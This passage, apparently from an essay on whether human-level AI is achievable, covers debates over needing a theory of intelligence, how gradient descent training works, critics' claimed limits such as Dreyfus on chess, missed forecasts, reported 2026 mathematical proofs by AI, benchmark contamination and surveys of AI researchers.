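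Many people who believed such machines were possible agreed that building them would require a theory of intelligence, and expected to develop one. Anissimov and Mijic, who had answered the jibe about operating systems by hoping for an organizing theory, took optics and aerospace as their models. They argued that big teams cooperate well in those fields because tested theories determine much of the design in advance.

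Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, treated attempts to do without a theory as a bad habit of the whole field. He describes a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how a network works can't be what makes it work. He then listed five popular plans for building AI without understanding it:

1. Buy a supercomputer as fast as a brain and run the best available neural networks on it.
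2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a brain and duplicate it.
5. Repeat evolution on a computer.

He granted that the last two would work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. But he compared people with such hopes to alchemists, who memorized what acids do and never noticed that they lacked chemistry.

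The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky that month, called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought a mind needs a great deal of content as well as a good structure, and that builders would have to find a way to give it large parts of what people already know.

The method AI companies later used most resembles the first plan, which was not among those Yudkowsky expected to work. Hanson was half right. The companies got a long way by feeding raw data into a general architecture, but most of that data was text written by people, so it contained much of the inherited knowledge he had called for.

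### How a model learns

A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, which start out as random numbers. In the first stage of training, the network receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates the network's error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half produces an error of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth produces an error of 4.6.

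The aim of training is to reduce the average error over all the examples, which Landgrebe and Smith write as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *f* is the network, *n* is the number of examples, *xᵢ* is the text so far in example *i*, *yᵢ* is the token that followed, and ℓ is the error on that example.

To reduce the average, the program works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that helps. A model with one weight is enough to show the procedure. Suppose it predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*, that *w* starts at 1, and that in the only example *x* is 2 and *y* is 6. The prediction is 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error is

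2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

which means that a larger *w* would reduce it. If the program moves *w* by 0.05 times the slope, in the opposite direction, *w* rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. After a second step *w* is 2.28 and the error is about 2.1. Further steps bring *w* ever closer to 3, although nobody told the program to divide 6 by 2.

Real training does the same with billions of weights and trillions of tokens. A network that can add will better predict what follows "48 + 37 =", so training favours weights that let it add. In a later stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and programs, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Like Turing's plan for a child machine, this stage relies on work often being easier to judge than to do.

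People choose the architecture, the data and the rule for adjusting weights, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. According to an article in Nautilus, people can know everything a network does, because it is just a computer program, and still understand very little about how or why it does it. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with their microchip, even though they could record every transistor.

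Researchers have worked out how some small networks do their tasks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues studied a tiny network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with trigonometric formulas, a method no one had planned. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large model writes a proof.

### Does this count as deliberate?

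A critic of the engineering assumption might say that a company that can't explain its own product built it by lucky accident.

People often produce things on purpose without knowing how the process works. Bakers made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive. This was not an accident, because they wanted risen bread and their method reliably produced it.

Training passes this test for overall performance. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, it predicted the model's final error from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. It was less able to predict which abilities would come with a given error. The builders got the more capable model they aimed for, but they found out what it could do by testing it.

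Yudkowsky had another reason for wanting a theory. He warned that people who built an AI without understanding it couldn't predict any kind of good outcome, and that for all they knew it might "go out and slaughter orphans". This may well be a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't affect the engineering assumption, which is only about whether people can produce the intelligence.

People can use a reliable method deliberately without a theory of why it works. But without a theory, it is hard to know how much the method can achieve. An engineer with a theory of flight can calculate whether a design will leave the ground, whereas AI builders have to extrapolate from a trend and then test what they have built.

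### Limits that critics named

Critics of AI have often supported general arguments with examples of things computers couldn't do at the time, and some of these examples are now old enough to check.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, made an early argument of this kind. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that AI researchers had misread their first successes. In his view, they assumed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so that what worked on simple tasks would work on the rest. He distinguished four kinds of intelligent activity and argued that programmers could handle only two of them. He held that significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. In his 1972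 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he included chess among the harder kinds because it has too many possibilities to calculate.

Dreyfus also pointed out in 1965 that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess. A ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. Two years later, Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack" (1967) annotated* records the match. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had never said a computer would never play chess. But his general claim did imply that a digital computer would not get very far at it, and in 1997 the digital computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

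Dreyfus was correct that people don't play chess by examining 200 million positions a second, but he wrongly inferred that a machine couldn't play well that way. More importantly, he was also correct that most human skill consists of know-how that nobody can write down as rules. Researchers made much faster progress once they let networks learn from examples instead of writing rules. In 2007 Dreyfus said he figured he had won. He had won the argument about rules, but these networks run on the kind of computer he had thought inadequate.

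Dembski also listed limits in 2002, though his argument about spirituality doesn't depend on what computers can do. He wrote that he had not seen neural networks or simulated evolution "understand language above the level of a three-year old," compose a Chopin prelude, or invent a device that works only when all of its many parts are in place.

He had also used a story about hiccups to show what computers lack. In the usual version, a man walks into a bar and asks for a glass of water. The bartender points a gun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. Most people eventually realize that the man had hiccups and the fright cured them, although the story never mentions hiccups. No program in 1999 could have worked that out. Present-day models can explain the story easily, but the explanation is widely available online, so this proves little. Better evidence came in April 2022, when Google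 researchers reported that their model PaLM could explain jokes that were not on the web.

Machines passed the proposed limit on language at about the same time. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam, which no three-year-old could do. Dembski could still point out that a child learns to talk from some tens of millions of words, while a model needs trillions, but that difference concerns how efficiently machines learn, not what they can eventually understand.

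The Chopin prelude is harder to judge. In the 1990s the composer David Cope's program wrote mazurkas in Chopin's style, and many expert listeners at the Eastman School of Music mistook one for real Chopin. This limit was therefore doubtful even before Dembski stated it. But Cope's program recombined fragments of Chopin's own pieces, and Dembski had specified that a computer must write "from scratch, not just by copying". Later networks compose piano music without a store of fragments. Whether any of it is as good as Chopin's is a matter of taste, and there is no agreed test.

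Dreyfus, writing about chess, and Dembski, writing about language, accurately described the computers of their day. Their examples seemed to apply beyond those computers because each man also had a general reason for expecting computers to fail. Computers can now do most of these things, so the examples no longer support the general reasons. This doesn't refute those reasons. Dembski can still hold that intelligence is more than computation, but he would need new examples. A good example would include an agreed test and an explanation of why later machines will fail it too.

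### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have an equally poor record. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted in the late 1950s that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took about forty years to come true. In 1965 he forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in 1985 they couldn't clean a hotel room or hold a conversation.

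Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine passed in 2000. Vinge's 1993 essay predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. According to Anissimov and Mijic, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom all considered a Singularity plausible between about 2025 and 2050.

More recent forecasts have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks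 the loudest predictions, which are probably not the most careful. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed a larger set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was about right on test scores and too low on the industry's revenue.

One computer that plays chess well refutes the claim that no computer can, but the absence of Simon's machines in 1985 refuted only his date. Such machines might still be built in 2035 or 2085. A long series of missed dates is a reason to distrust the people who set them, and perhaps to suspect that the problem is harder than it looks, but it can't show that the problem has no solution.

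### How things stand in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that Koellner had used as an example of a question nobody could answer. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

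In September OpenAI had published a solution to another problem with a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can ever develop infinite speeds. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of nonstop work for a single agent. On this one problem, the agents came close to what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence.

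These results are counterexamples to the old premise in one important field, mathematics, because machines that nobody fully understands have solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The results don't show that the same machines are good at most other things.

The Remote Labor Index is a better measure of general usefulness. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the measure, and the best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large rise in thirteen months, but the model still fell short of an ordinary professional on most of the projects, and greater-than-human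 machine intelligence has to beat the best people on most tasks.

Models also make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

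The drop from about 97% to 86% gives a clue about what kind of mistakes these are. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, repeating them would make no difference to its score. If its mistakes were random, with a 3% chance on each try, it would get a question right five times in a row with a probability of

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

Many of the mistakes must therefore be lapses on questions the model can usually answer. Lapses matter most in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices an error, will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. Mathematics suits such an agent because Lean catches every lapse and the agent can try again.

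### The dispute over benchmarks

Defenders of AGI often point to rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply that the scores are weak evidence of intelligence. Their main objection is contamination, meaning that the training data includes the test questions or their answers. A model can then repeat an answer instead of working it out.

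Their leading example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 programming problems from real open-source projects. A program passes if its solution satisfies the project's own tests. The best models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

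Memorized solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct answers make it look worse. The 59.4% covers only problems that a model had failed, where one would expect most of the bad tests to be. That is 82 problems, or about a sixth of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If nobody could honestly pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. So the audit shows that the benchmark had become nearly useless for comparing the best models, but it doesn't show that they can't program.

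A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that was unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it appeared, compared with more than 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap.

Other kinds of test also have problems. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing text, presumably because the questions were in their training data. Models that grade other models tend to prefer longer answers and answers with citations. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers, allowed some companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Picking the best result can raise a score even if no version is better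 than the others. If ten versions are equally good and chance moves their ratings by about 10 points either way, the highest-rated one will look about 15 points better than it is.

Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They are right that a benchmark score alone is poor evidence of general intelligence. But they also say that these failures don't vindicate their thesis, because a flawed test can't show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent. They add that models continue to improve on tests that resist contamination, though by less.

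### Problems whose answers nobody had

Contamination can't explain a proof of an open problem. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so no training data can have contained one. A model also couldn't have gained credit with a long or confident answer, because the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones.

The ingredients of a proof can be in the training data even if the proof isn't. Claude had learned from a large part of published mathematics, but so had every human who worked on the problem. The Navier–Stokes result raises a more specific doubt, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea, but the agents would still have had to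 turn it into a complete proof.

The new proofs are very long token sequences that were absent from the training material, so they also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about such sequences. The best defence would be that mathematics is the wrong place to test the prediction, because a proof in Lean belongs to what they call a logic system, with fixed rules, while their argument is about open environments such as conversations and societies. This reply is consistent with their theory, but it is a large concession, because designing algorithms and chips is partly mathematical, and a machine that was superhuman only at such work might be enough to start Good's intelligence explosion.

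The Remote Labor Index is closer to the open world that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, and its creators kept nearly all of the projects private to prevent contamination. Companies can still train their models for freelance work in general, but if that training makes a model good at freelance work, its higher score reflects a real ability.

Landgrebe and Smith propose a fair test. It would use data from changing, open environments, keep that data out of training, renew it constantly, and be hard to optimize for. They are confident that machines will fail it. The results would support them only if machines kept doing poorly as models improved, while people taking the same test did well. If machines came to match people year after year, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain how a model can cope with an environment that, on their theory, no model can capture.

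### What AI researchers expect

The mathematical results also came sooner than experts expected. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about 39 tasks for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave AI less than an even chance of achieving six of the tasks within ten years, and one of those six, solving one of the million-dollar mathematical problems, took less than three years. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes, a quarter of the experts put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

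Progress in programming also outpaced forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set soon after the survey closed. In the nine months to May 2026, the experts raised their estimates of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

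They still disagree widely about dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade such forecasts, contrasts two other predictions. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050, and defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they put the date at 2116.

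Few surveys ask whether human-level AI will ever come. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered the newest large survey in November. More than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but someone could hold that view while doubting that AGI is possible. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question. In its survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Anyone who thinks AGI will never come should have disagreed, so such people were probably no more than a quarter of the sample. The true figure may be much lower, because a researcher could also disagree on the grounds that a war or a ban might prevent AGI.

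O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. These respondents doubted one method, and most of them may expect another to succeed.

Müller and Bostrom did offer "never" as an answer in an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups of experts when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group. Of the 170 people who took part, seven, or about 4%, said the chance would never reach 50%. Twenty-eight said it would never reach 90%, but most of them must have expected it to reach 50%.
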